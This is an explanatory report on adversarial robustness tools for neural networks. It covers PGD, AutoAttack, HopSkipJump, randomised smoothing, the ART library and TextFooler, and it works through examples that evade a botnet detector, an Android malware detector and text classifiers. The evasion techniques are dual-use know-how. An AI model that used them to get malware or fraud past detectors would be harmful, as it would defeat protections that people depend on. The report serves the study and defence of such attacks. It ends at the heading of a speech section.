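# General-purpose and domain-specific tools for testing the robustness of neural networks

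## What a robustness tool is made of

A robustness tool is software that searches for inputs on which a trained machine-learning model fails, trains the model to withstand such inputs, or proves that none exist within stated limits. The models are mostly neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that are tuned on examples paired with correct answers (labels). *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara et al., 2026) defines robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep predicting reliably under specified changes to its input. Some changes are deliberate, as when a fraudster edits a loan application until the model approves it. Others are accidental, such as fog on a camera lens. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti et al., 2022) uses "adversarial robustness" for resistance to deliberate changes and "natural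 robustness" for resistance to noise, bad light and similar conditions.

Developers of a robustness tool must decide how much it should assume. A general-purpose tool assumes little about the type of data or the network inside the model, so that the same software might work on photographs, bank records and speech. A domain-specific tool relies on knowledge of one kind of data or task, such as which words are synonyms or which columns of a table must add up. Both kinds are available. Of the 28 open-source tools that Owotogbe and colleagues found on GitHub, 13 target deep-learning models, four target models that process text, three target large language models, and one targets models that work on graphs.

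### Testing, debugging and red-teaming

Robustness testing means running a model on changed inputs and counting the failures. Debugging also involves finding the cause. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as diagnosing and fixing model errors. These errors can come from more than mistakes in the code. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) defines a bug as anything that contaminates the learning or prediction process and so leads to wrong predictions, such as wrong labels in the training data or spurious correlations.

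Red-teaming means searching as an adversary would. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces it to military war-gaming, in which a red team attacked its own side's plans. The practice later spread to cybersecurity and then to AI development. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a red team as a group of people authorized to emulate an adversary's attack (quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, 2025). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for a broader exercise that also covers development processes, incentives and the setting in which people will use the system, none of which a software tool can attack.

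A spam filter might let a message through when the sender replaces every letter "o" with a zero. A tester measures how many spam messages get past the filter this way. Someone debugging the filter looks for the cause, and may find that the training messages contained no such spellings. A red team would start with what a spammer could easily try, and might find a different weakness.

### The five pieces

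A robustness tool has five parts: an interface to the model, a perturbation set, a check on validity and labels, a search procedure and a score. In many tools, one or two of these are only implicit.

The interface is the code that passes inputs to the model and brings results back. With black-box access the tool gets outputs only, which is enough for some attacks. White-box access adds the weights and the gradients. A gradient, here, is a list that gives, for each number in the input, how fast the model's error rises as that number rises. The interface looks like plumbing, but it ages. Tools depend on the programming frameworks in which people build networks, chiefly PyTorch and TensorFlow, and these keep changing. On 21 January 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues found, only five of the 28 tools had received a code change in the previous 180 days. (A tool without recent changes may still run perfectly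 well, as they point out.)

The perturbation set, *S*, contains all the changes to an input that a test allows. For images, *S* is usually a box, meaning that every pixel may go up or down by at most some small amount ε, independently of the others. This is a limit on the *L*∞ distance, the largest change to any one value. Tocchetti and colleagues list two common alternatives, the number of values that changed (*L*0) and the straight-line distance (*L*2). For text, *S* might instead be a list of permitted word swaps.

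A change inside *S* is useful as a test only if the changed input is valid, meaning that it belongs to the task and breaks none of its rules, and keeps its label, meaning that the original answer is still correct. Deleting "not" from a film review, for example, leaves a valid sentence with the opposite meaning. Images can lose their labels too. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes that if each pixel can move by more than half its full range, every picture can be turned into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can recognise. Most image tools have no separate check for validity or labels, and their builders instead keep ε small and rely on the box.

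The search procedure picks changes from *S* to try. The score turns the results into a number, most often robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack.

Other sources use slightly different categories. *TextAttack* (2020), which presents a widely used tool for attacking language models, builds every attack from a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. The transformation and some of the constraints make up the perturbation set, the remaining constraints are the validity check, and the goal function defines success for the score. NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Goals fall under the score, capabilities under the perturbation set, and knowledge under the interface.

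### The attack problem and projected gradient descent

Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attack problem is then to find the change *d* in *S* that does the most damage:

$$\max_{d \in S} \; L(f(x+d),\, y)$$

The formula holds *y* fixed, on the assumption that the label stays correct when the input changes. It has no term for validity, so any rule about what a real input looks like has to be included in *S* or checked separately.

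The standard general attack on this problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (As it climbs towards higher loss, "ascent" would be the better word; the name comes from descending on the negative of the loss.) It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the permitted region around *x*.
2. Run the model there and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move each number in the input by a fixed step α in that direction.
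4. Project the result back into the permitted region. With a box, this just means setting any number that has gone too far to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then see whether the model gets the final input wrong.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and *t* for the number of steps so far:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)$$

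On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01. The steps add up to 0.4, enough to move a pixel value from its original level to the edge of the range ε allows. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

Loss surfaces of neural networks have many separate peaks, so PGD might often stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended in many different places but at closely similar losses. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but conceded that isolated higher peaks may exist.

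Even with the same network and perturbation set, the score depends on how hard the tool searches. One of their MNIST networks classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy was 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit, provided the attacked inputs keep their labels and obey the rules, because a better search could find more errors. Only a certificate, a proof that no change within *S* alters the model's answer, can rule this out.

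The same formula gives a defence. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ so that even the worst permitted change does little harm, on average over the data:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{d \in S} L(f_\theta(x+d),\, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of examples, replaces the originals with the attacked versions, and updates the weights as usual. The mathematical justification is that, by Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a useful direction for updating the weights. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues admit, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in their experiments.

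Training against a weak search produces a weak defence. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM and a large ε, the networks adapted to the narrow family of inputs that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained with PGD sometimes collapsed into giving the same answer for every input. The method also typically takes eight to ten times as much computation as normal training, according to *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022).

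### Feature space, problem space and a traffic record

PGD edits numbers, and the edited numbers may not correspond to anything in the world. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) provides the vocabulary for this problem. The problem space contains the real objects, such as sentences, recordings and program files. A feature mapping turns each object into a list of numbers in the feature space. A feature-space attack edits the list, while a problem-space attack edits the object, which the mapping then turns into a new list. The difference hardly matters for images, because the pixels are the numbers. In software and many other domains, one cannot run the mapping backwards, so a search may arrive at a list that belongs to no object.

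Suppose a model detects botnets, networks of hijacked computers, from records of their traffic. One record has 10 connections, 120 bytes per connection and 1,200 bytes in total. Dyrmishi and colleagues use these three columns to illustrate that in every real record, connections times bytes per connection equals total bytes. Now let *S* be a box in which each column may move by up to 5%, and suppose the gradient is positive in all three columns. PGD will push every column to its upper limit and return 10.5 connections, 126 bytes per connection and 1,260 bytes in total. No real record could have these values, because 10.5 times 126 is 1,323 and there is no such thing as half a connection. Rounding up to 11 connections increases the mismatch, because the product is then 1,386.

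The model will still return an answer for an invalid record, and a tool without a validity check will include that answer in the score. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) reports that plain PGD fooled a botnet detector on every record, but none of the records it produced was valid.

There are two ways to get a valid record. The first is to change the features directly while preserving the arithmetic relations between them. When one column is the ratio of two others, *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) lets the gradient change one of the three, holds another fixed and recalculates the third. Raising total bytes to 1,260 and keeping the 10 connections gives a recalculated average of 126 bytes per connection. The second way is to work in the problem space by sending real traffic. One extra connection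 of 120 bytes gives 11 connections and 1,320 bytes, and the columns agree because the mapping calculates them from actual packets. However, the 5% box excludes this record and any other with a different number of connections, because the smallest possible change to a count of 10 is 10%.

A valid input can still be unrealistic. An input is realistic only if it could arise in the world or an attacker could make it there. For example, nine connections of 120 bytes make a valid record of 1,080 bytes, but a botnet that needs all ten of its connections to work could not send it. For this reason, Chernikova and Oprea let their attacker add traffic but never remove any. Pierazzi and colleagues set four requirements for a problem-space attack. The attacker must be able to carry out the change. The object must keep its function, so the botnet must still reach its controller. A human analyst should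 find the result plausible. Finally, the change must survive any cleaning before the input reaches the model, so padding with empty connections fails if a filter drops them.

### Generality in data and in architecture

A tool can be called "general-purpose" because it works across kinds of data or because it works across architectures (the ways networks are put together). A tool that does one does not necessarily do the other. Tocchetti and colleagues likewise separate architectures from tasks when they sort the literature.

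| Piece | What the data affects | What the architecture affects |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The format of an input | Whether gradients exist, and how costly they are |
| Perturbation set | Nearly everything | Little |
| Validity and label check | Everything | Nothing |
| Search procedure | Whether small numerical steps make sense | How gradients reach the input; whether outputs are random |
| Score | What counts as a failure in the task | Whether there is a label to compare or a generated sample to judge |

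Three architectures matter most here. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how strongly each patch matches them. Later layers do the same with the results of earlier ones. The MNIST network above is convolutional, with 32 filters in its first layer and 64 in its second.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time, such as a word or a slice of sound. It uses the same weights at every step and carries a running summary (the hidden state) from each step to the next. The gradient for the first element therefore has to pass back through all the later steps.

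A diffusion network generates things rather than classifying them. It is trained to remove noise from corrupted examples. To make a picture, it starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, often over dozens of steps or more. The part that removes the noise is often a convolutional network, so "diffusion" describes a procedure as much as an architecture. Two runs with the same request normally give different pictures, and there is often no single correct *y* to put into the attack objective.

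PGD works on many architectures, since it needs only a usable gradient, but on fewer kinds of data, because it needs inputs that can change by small independent amounts. Simonetto and colleagues built an attack that uses evolutionary search to alter records, keeping those that best combine a wrong answer, a small change and compliance with the data's rules. Someone has to write those rules for each kind of data, but the search uses only the model's output probabilities, so it ran on random forests, which are collections of decision trees and have no gradient, as well as on neural networks.

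## The case for general-purpose tools

The simplest argument for a general-purpose tool is that it saves work. PGD needs only a model's outputs and gradients, so a programmer who writes it for a standard interface can run it on every model with that interface. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a Python library from IBM, usually called ART, that has 17 attacks and supports nine machine-learning libraries. Writing each attack separately for each library could take up to 153 programs. ART needs 17 attacks and ten adapters, one for each library plus an extra one because TensorFlow's two major versions have separate adapters.

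Supporters also want comparable scores. The team that invents a defence usually tests it too, and chooses the attack, the step size and the number of steps. A weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argued that so many published defences had later failed that a new one was very hard to judge without an independent test. With a general tool, anyone can run the same test with the same settings on anyone else's model.

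### One interface for many models

To use ART, a tester puts the trained model in a wrapper, a piece of code that translates between the model's own library and ART. Every wrapped model has a `predict` call, which takes inputs and returns a score for each class. Wrapped neural networks also have `loss_gradient`, which takes inputs and labels and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, and `class_gradient`, which returns the gradients of the class scores with respect to the inputs. Most attacks need only these three calls. ART's version of PGD calls `loss_gradient` at each step, and its code is the same whether PyTorch or TensorFlow computes the gradient. The tester runs the attack's `generate` function to get the changed inputs, passes them to `predict` and counts the errors.

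ART's parts can also be combined. Its adversarial trainer accepts any of the attacks, or several in rotation. If a model compresses every picture before classifying it, the wrapper passes the gradient back through the compression, or through an approximation where the compression has no usable gradient. The model can even be a plain Python function that returns predictions but no gradients.

Tree ensembles, such as random forests, are close to that extreme. A decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, and its output can change only when a number crosses a threshold. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. A tree ensemble in ART has no `loss_gradient` call, so the tester can't use FGSM, PGD or any other attack that relies on gradients. The main remaining attacks are ZOO, which uses output probabilities, and Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump,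 which use only the predicted label. Another ART wrapper estimates gradients from repeated predictions, but on a tree the estimate is zero unless some of the trial inputs cross a threshold. ART does provide tools specific to trees, including a `get_trees` call that returns the trees themselves and a verification method for tree ensembles.

ART handles differences between architectures better than differences between kinds of data. Nicolae and colleagues assume images in most of their mathematics, and ART's basic wrapper records only an input's shape and its lowest and highest permitted values. It can't record a rule such as "connections times bytes per connection equals total bytes", so running ART's PGD on the botnet records from the previous section would produce the same impossible traffic.

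Foolbox, another well-known library, concentrates on attacks. In their survey of tools on GitHub, Owotogbe and colleagues count 55 attacks and no defences in Foolbox, compared with 74 attacks and 37 defences in ART by January 2026.

### Attacks that need only the answer

If a general attack is one that works on any model, the most general attacks are those that need the least access to it. Black-box attacks are either score-based, using the probability of each class, or decision-based, using only the predicted label. An attacker with neither gradients nor scores can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same inputs fool the target. This requires a good substitute and sometimes part of the target's training data.

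Boundary Attack avoids the substitute. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and takes random steps towards the original, keeping each step that leaves the model wrong and discarding the rest. The discarded steps make it slow. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a use for them, since a step that restores the right answer also carries information about where the boundary between the two answers lies. Their attack works as follows:

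1. Blend the original input with more and more random noise until the model's answer changes.
2. Search the line between the original and this misclassified input. Test the midpoint, keep the half in which the answer changes, and repeat, stopping just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. From there, try small steps in many random directions (100 in the first round). Record +1 if the model is wrong after the step and −1 if it is right.
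4. Multiply each direction by its +1 or −1 and take the average. The result points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region where the model is wrong.
5. Move in that direction, halving the step until the new point is misclassified.
6. Go back to step 2. The search along the line pulls the point towards the original again, usually to a place nearer than before.

The average in step 4 stands in for the gradient. With $x_t$ for the current point, $u_b$ for the random directions, δ for the small step length and φ for the +1 or −1, it is

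$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \varphi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

Chen and colleagues proved that, for a point exactly on a smooth boundary, the expected direction approaches the true gradient direction as δ shrinks. In practice the search stops slightly to one side of the boundary, so the numbers of +1s and −1s are unequal. The full algorithm subtracts their average from each φ to make the estimate less noisy.

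HopSkipJump was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a deep convolutional network. After 1,000 queries per picture, the median *L*2 distance between the original and the misclassified version was 0.56 for HopSkipJump, 2.78 for Boundary Attack and 2.07 for Opt Attack, another method that uses only labels. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13, 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. When the goal was a specific wrong answer, HopSkipJump needed between 5,000 and 10,000 queries to match the distances that white-box attacks reach.

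It did less well on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. It had not converged after 25,000 queries, and attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer still did worse than the white-box ones. Chen and colleagues give a limit of 1,800 requests a minute for Google's image service. At that rate, 25,000 queries take about 14 minutes per picture.

HopSkipJump can run on a random forest, since all it needs is a label, although the proofs assume a smooth boundary and a forest has a jagged one. Its assumptions about data matter more. Steps 1 and 2 blend two inputs and treat the blend as another input, which is reasonable for photographs and meaningless for sentences. All the experiments used images. (Other researchers have since tried the attack on tabular data, with results that come up later.)

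### AutoAttack and a common yardstick

Even with a shared library, a tester can choose bad settings that make a comparison unfair. Croce and Hein aimed to remove these choices. They traced many inflated scores to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class).

Cross-entropy fails when a model is very confident. Suppose a network's raw scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions. The probability of the correct class, however, now rounds to exactly 1 on a computer, the gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The network looks robust and is just as easy to fool as before. Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where $z_y$ is the raw score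 of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

In the example, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5.

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. The only remaining setting is the number of steps, which is fixed at 100.

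AutoAttack, their complete battery, runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a score-based attack that tries random changes, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks in the battery fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the battery with the same settings on 49 models from published defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The remaining model's result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, and its original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts.

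Three of the models show why the battery has several attacks. One is a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which has the problem of scale described above. Another uses k-Winners-Take-All, a defence by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so tiny changes in the input make the predictions jump and the gradients become useless. The third is the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

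| | Atzmon | k-Winners-Take-All | Mądry, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.30 | 79.28 | 98.53 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 79.67 | 39.99 | 90.57 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 41.16 | 32.34 | 90.57 |
| FAB | 40.73 | 79.28 | 93.69 |
| Square Attack | 47.99 | 20.44 | 88.56 |
| All four together | 40.22 | 18.50 | 88.50 |
| Originally reported | 43.17 | 52.4 | 89.62 |

FAB found no errors in the k-Winners-Take-All model, while Square Attack made it misclassify most inputs. This is a good result for general tools, because AutoAttack, which includes both attacks, exposed the flaw without being adapted to a defence that hides gradients.

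Even "parameter-free" attacks, however, sometimes have to be adapted to the model. For defences that contain randomness, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 runs, dropped FAB and adjusted Square Attack. Someone has to know that the model is random before making these changes, and the same issue arises for defences that use diffusion networks. The attacks also don't suit every task. The DLR loss uses the third-highest score, and the version in AutoAttack also uses the fourth, so neither is defined for a model that only separates spam from legitimate mail or botnet traffic from normal traffic.

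RobustBench, a public benchmark for image classifiers, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. Its leaderboard covered more than 120 defence models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each defence's robust accuracy under AutoAttack so that defences can be compared. It also lists the best known accuracy, the figure from the strongest evaluation so far, because a better attack on a particular defence may exist.

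### A certificate for any classifier

All these attacks give upper limits on robustness, whereas randomised smoothing gives a guaranteed lower limit and treats the classifier as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn any classifier that does well on noisy inputs into one with certified robustness.

The method replaces the original classifier *f* with a smoothed classifier *g*. To classify an input *x*, *g* makes many copies of it, adds independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every copy, runs *f* on all of them, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability *p* under the noise, with *p* above one half, then no change to *x* with an *L*2 length below *R* can alter the answer of *g*, where

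$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 0.9, *R* is about 0.64. With *p* at 0.99 it is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case for *f*. Changing *x* moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the top answer with probability *p* at the original centre, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from *x*, and the top answer's share stays above one half until the centre reaches it. Any other classifier with the same *p* is at least as hard to attack, so the radius holds for every architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the guarantee is tight, meaning that *p* alone cannot justify a larger radius.

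In practice the tester has to estimate *p* by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) accordingly describes it as a probabilistic guarantee. Sampling also limits the radius. If *f* gives the same answer on all of 100,000 noisy copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99993, which certifies a radius of about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. A larger radius requires more noise or many more runs, and *f* makes more mistakes when there is more noise.

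Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, meaning that *g* classified 49% of the pictures correctly with a guarantee that no change shorter than 0.5 would alter the classification. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet. But 0.5 is a small distance for pictures of this size. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about a third of one brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255.

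High dimension also complicates the comparison with attacks. In their ImageNet tests, Croce and Hein let each input value change by up to 4/255, which defines a box around the original image. The *L*2 distance to the corners of such a box grows with the square root of the number of input values, so it is 0.44 for an MNIST digit, 0.87 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 6.1 for an ImageNet picture. To cover the whole ImageNet box, even with *p* at 0.999, σ would have to be about 2, twice the full range from black to white, and that much noise would obscure nearly all of the picture. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes a line of negative results on smoothing, as well as attempts to certify regions of other shapes.

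Normal noise with one σ gives a ball that is equally wide in every direction, which makes little sense for non-image data such as a record with connections in one column and bytes in another. The noisy copies would also include records with 10.3 connections. Smoothing works with any classifier, but its certificate is useful only where *L*2 distance is meaningful. Some variants instead certify specific transformations, such as rotation. Even for images, the theorem doesn't cover changes larger than *R*, which an attacker can still make. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues as an example of an attack on certified defences.

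### Defences that need their own attack

The best-known objection to a fixed battery of attacks is that each defence can fail in its own way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the published claims. Almost all of these defences had already faced adaptive attacks by their own inventors, so weak attacks from a standard library were not the main reason for those claims. The inventors had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without rethinking it.

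Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence was weak, wrote a loss to exploit the weakness, and revised it when the attack failed. Their attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers. When a defence had many components, they often found one or two that mattered and attacked those. In other cases the original loss was the problem, because even maximising it perfectly might not have produced an error. They sorted their methods into six themes, none of which applies to more than seven of the thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated".

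Tramèr and colleagues report that they needed no new techniques. They used gradient descent, averaging over randomness, black-box search, and BPDA, which runs a component with no usable gradient as normal but substitutes a similar, smoother function when calculating the gradient. All of these are general methods, and ART had versions of several. The defences' inventors had lacked judgement about which method to use and what loss to give it. A library can supply the methods, but a person still has to design the adaptive attack.

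The missing knowledge is about the defence, and is not domain knowledge in the sense of this report. Tramèr and colleagues tested every defence against changes of limited numerical size, as its inventors had done, and exploited facts about the defence. Their results show that a general battery of tests needs an expert on the defence, but not that this expert has to know about grammar, accounting or acoustics.

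Later work has not answered the objection. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* also concludes that people should design adaptive attacks by hand for specific defences. The 2022 work on automatically constructed ensembles introduced a program that assembles a battery of attacks from AutoAttack's four. This is a step towards automation, but the program only chooses among known attacks, whereas Tramèr and colleagues read a defence's code and wrote a new loss for it.

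Croce and Hein claimed only that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defence. A defence that passes it has withstood four particular attacks, but an adaptive attack may still break it.

### Who keeps the tools working

Maintenance is a more practical concern, and it grows with every framework that a general library supports. Owotogbe and colleagues counted five tools that had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026, 22 that were inactive, and one that was archived (made read-only by its owner). A typical tool becomes inactive after about three years. Leaving out the archived tool, they estimate a median of 40.63 months from a project's first change to inactivity, although another passage in the study gives 34.7 months.

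Even popular tools can stop being updated. CleverHans, one of the oldest general libraries, has more than 6,400 stars on GitHub, the most of any tool in the study, but was last changed in 2023. Foolbox was last changed in 2024. AutoAttack's own code has not changed since 2023, but this matters less because a tool used as a standard for comparison should stay the same. A tool can be inactive because it is finished, but it is worth checking that it works with current versions of PyTorch or TensorFlow before relying on it.

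The five active tools are ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, LLMart and ASTRA-RL. ART and SecML-Torch are general libraries, whereas SecML-Malware is for malware detectors and LLMart is for large language models. Some of the inactive tools are also specialised, including TextAttack and two others for text. Five active tools are too few to tell whether general or specialised tools last longer.

One advantage of generality may be that a broad library can attract enough people to maintain it. ART, for example, has had 109 contributors and is backed by the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm. Breadth also creates maintenance work. By the time of the study, ART had closed 903 reported issues, taking an average of 173 days each. Across all 28 tools, Owotogbe and colleagues found that many maintenance requests concerned interfaces and compatibility rather than better attacks.

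Their categories of target system extend to vision-language models and federated learning (training across many separate devices), but not to speech. This may be partly because the search covered only Python projects and took its search terms from 11 tools the researchers already knew. Still, a team testing a speech recogniser would find no dedicated tool on the list and would have to adapt a general library or write its own.

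## The case for domain-specific tests

Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation set *S* as much as on the model. If *S* includes changes that can't happen, the test counts failures that will never occur in use, and if it omits changes that do happen, a model can pass the test and still fail in use. AutoAttack made the search stronger and the settings fairer, but it left *S* as a simple region of small numerical changes. Supporters of domain-specific tests argue that, for most data, such a region has both faults. In the botnet example, the 5% box contained traffic records that could not exist and excluded a real one with a single extra connection. Supporters therefore argue that a tester should work out what can change in the real object before choosing a search.

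### Why an attacker can't start from the numbers

An attacker who has found a useful list of features often can't convert it back into an object. The list may match no object, as with the impossible botnet records, or several. If a spam filter counts words, for example, two messages with the same words in a different order produce the same counts. Pierazzi and colleagues find both obstacles in most domains.

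If the feature mapping is differentiable, as it is when a speech recogniser computes features from a sound wave, the attacker can pass the gradient back through it to the object. Feature mappings for software are usually not differentiable. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector that records which permissions, web addresses and components an app contains, by copying working code from harmless apps into a malicious one. Code that opens a new screen, for example, also needs the code that defines the screen and the statements that prepare its inputs. This extra code adds features of its own, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. These features aren't chosen by following a gradient, so they may help or hurt the attack, and the attacker can rarely calculate which in advance.

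A problem-space attack must meet four requirements. It can use only available transformations, which are edits that the attacker can make automatically. The Android attack only adds code, so it can't break the malware by deleting something. The attack must also preserve semantics, which means that the original and the altered object give the same results on a chosen set of tests. Tests are used because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing. The remaining requirements are plausibility, which usually needs human judges, and robustness to preprocessing such as noise filtering or image compression.

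General attacks still have a firm role. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that real objects impose. A certificate that covered every feature change open to real objects would therefore rule out real attacks too. A successful feature-space attack guarantees a real one only when the attacker has edits that can produce every permitted feature change, as with the pixels of an image.

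### Text: swapping words

A sentence has no small numerical steps. A network represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector), and a small step away from the vector for "contrived" will normally land on one that belongs to no word. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that searches over words instead. It uses the model's labels and confidence scores but no gradients, and works as follows:

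1. Delete each word in turn and see how far the score for the correct label falls. Rank the words by this fall, and ignore very common words such as "the".
2. Take the highest-ranked word and collect up to 50 near-synonyms. These are words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
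4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence. Compare the new sentence with the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns whole sentences into vectors, and discard candidates that change the meaning too much.
5. If any surviving candidate changes the model's answer, choose the one that best preserves the meaning, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, and move to the next word.

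One of the film reviews in the TextFooler experiments reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Suppose, using invented scores, that the model gives the label "negative" 0.95, which falls to 0.70 without "contrived" and to 0.90 without "totally". These drops of 0.25 and 0.05 are the words' importance scores, so TextFooler tries to replace "contrived" first. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the gain in the new label's score. In the actual attack, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully". A reader would still call the review negative, but the model's predicted label changed.

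On short film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 78.0% to 2.8% and that of a recurrent network from 80.7% to 3.1%. BERT, a larger network already trained on a great deal of other text, fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack on BERT changed about one word in six and took 166 queries per review on average. Much of the drop came from the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3%.

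The checks in steps 3 and 4 rely on knowledge of language. Without the sentence comparison, BERT's accuracy falls further, to 6.2%, but the altered sentences are also less similar in meaning to the originals on average. In a sentence about animated faces, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the check, but described the faces as "very diction" when it didn't. A tester who skipped the check would report a weaker model partly because more of the test was nonsense.

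Even with the checks, some labels change. Human judges gave the altered text the same label as the original 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% of the time for a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore not errors. Jin and colleagues give an example in which "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not. The same swap would do no harm in a film review, so the tester needs knowledge of the task as well as a list of synonyms. Substitutions can also introduce grammatical errors, as when "biking" becomes "motorcycle". A later attack in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reduced the rate of grammatical errors by at least 30% compared with TextFooler, though some of its substitutes were still not synonyms.

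### Speech: hiding below the threshold of hearing

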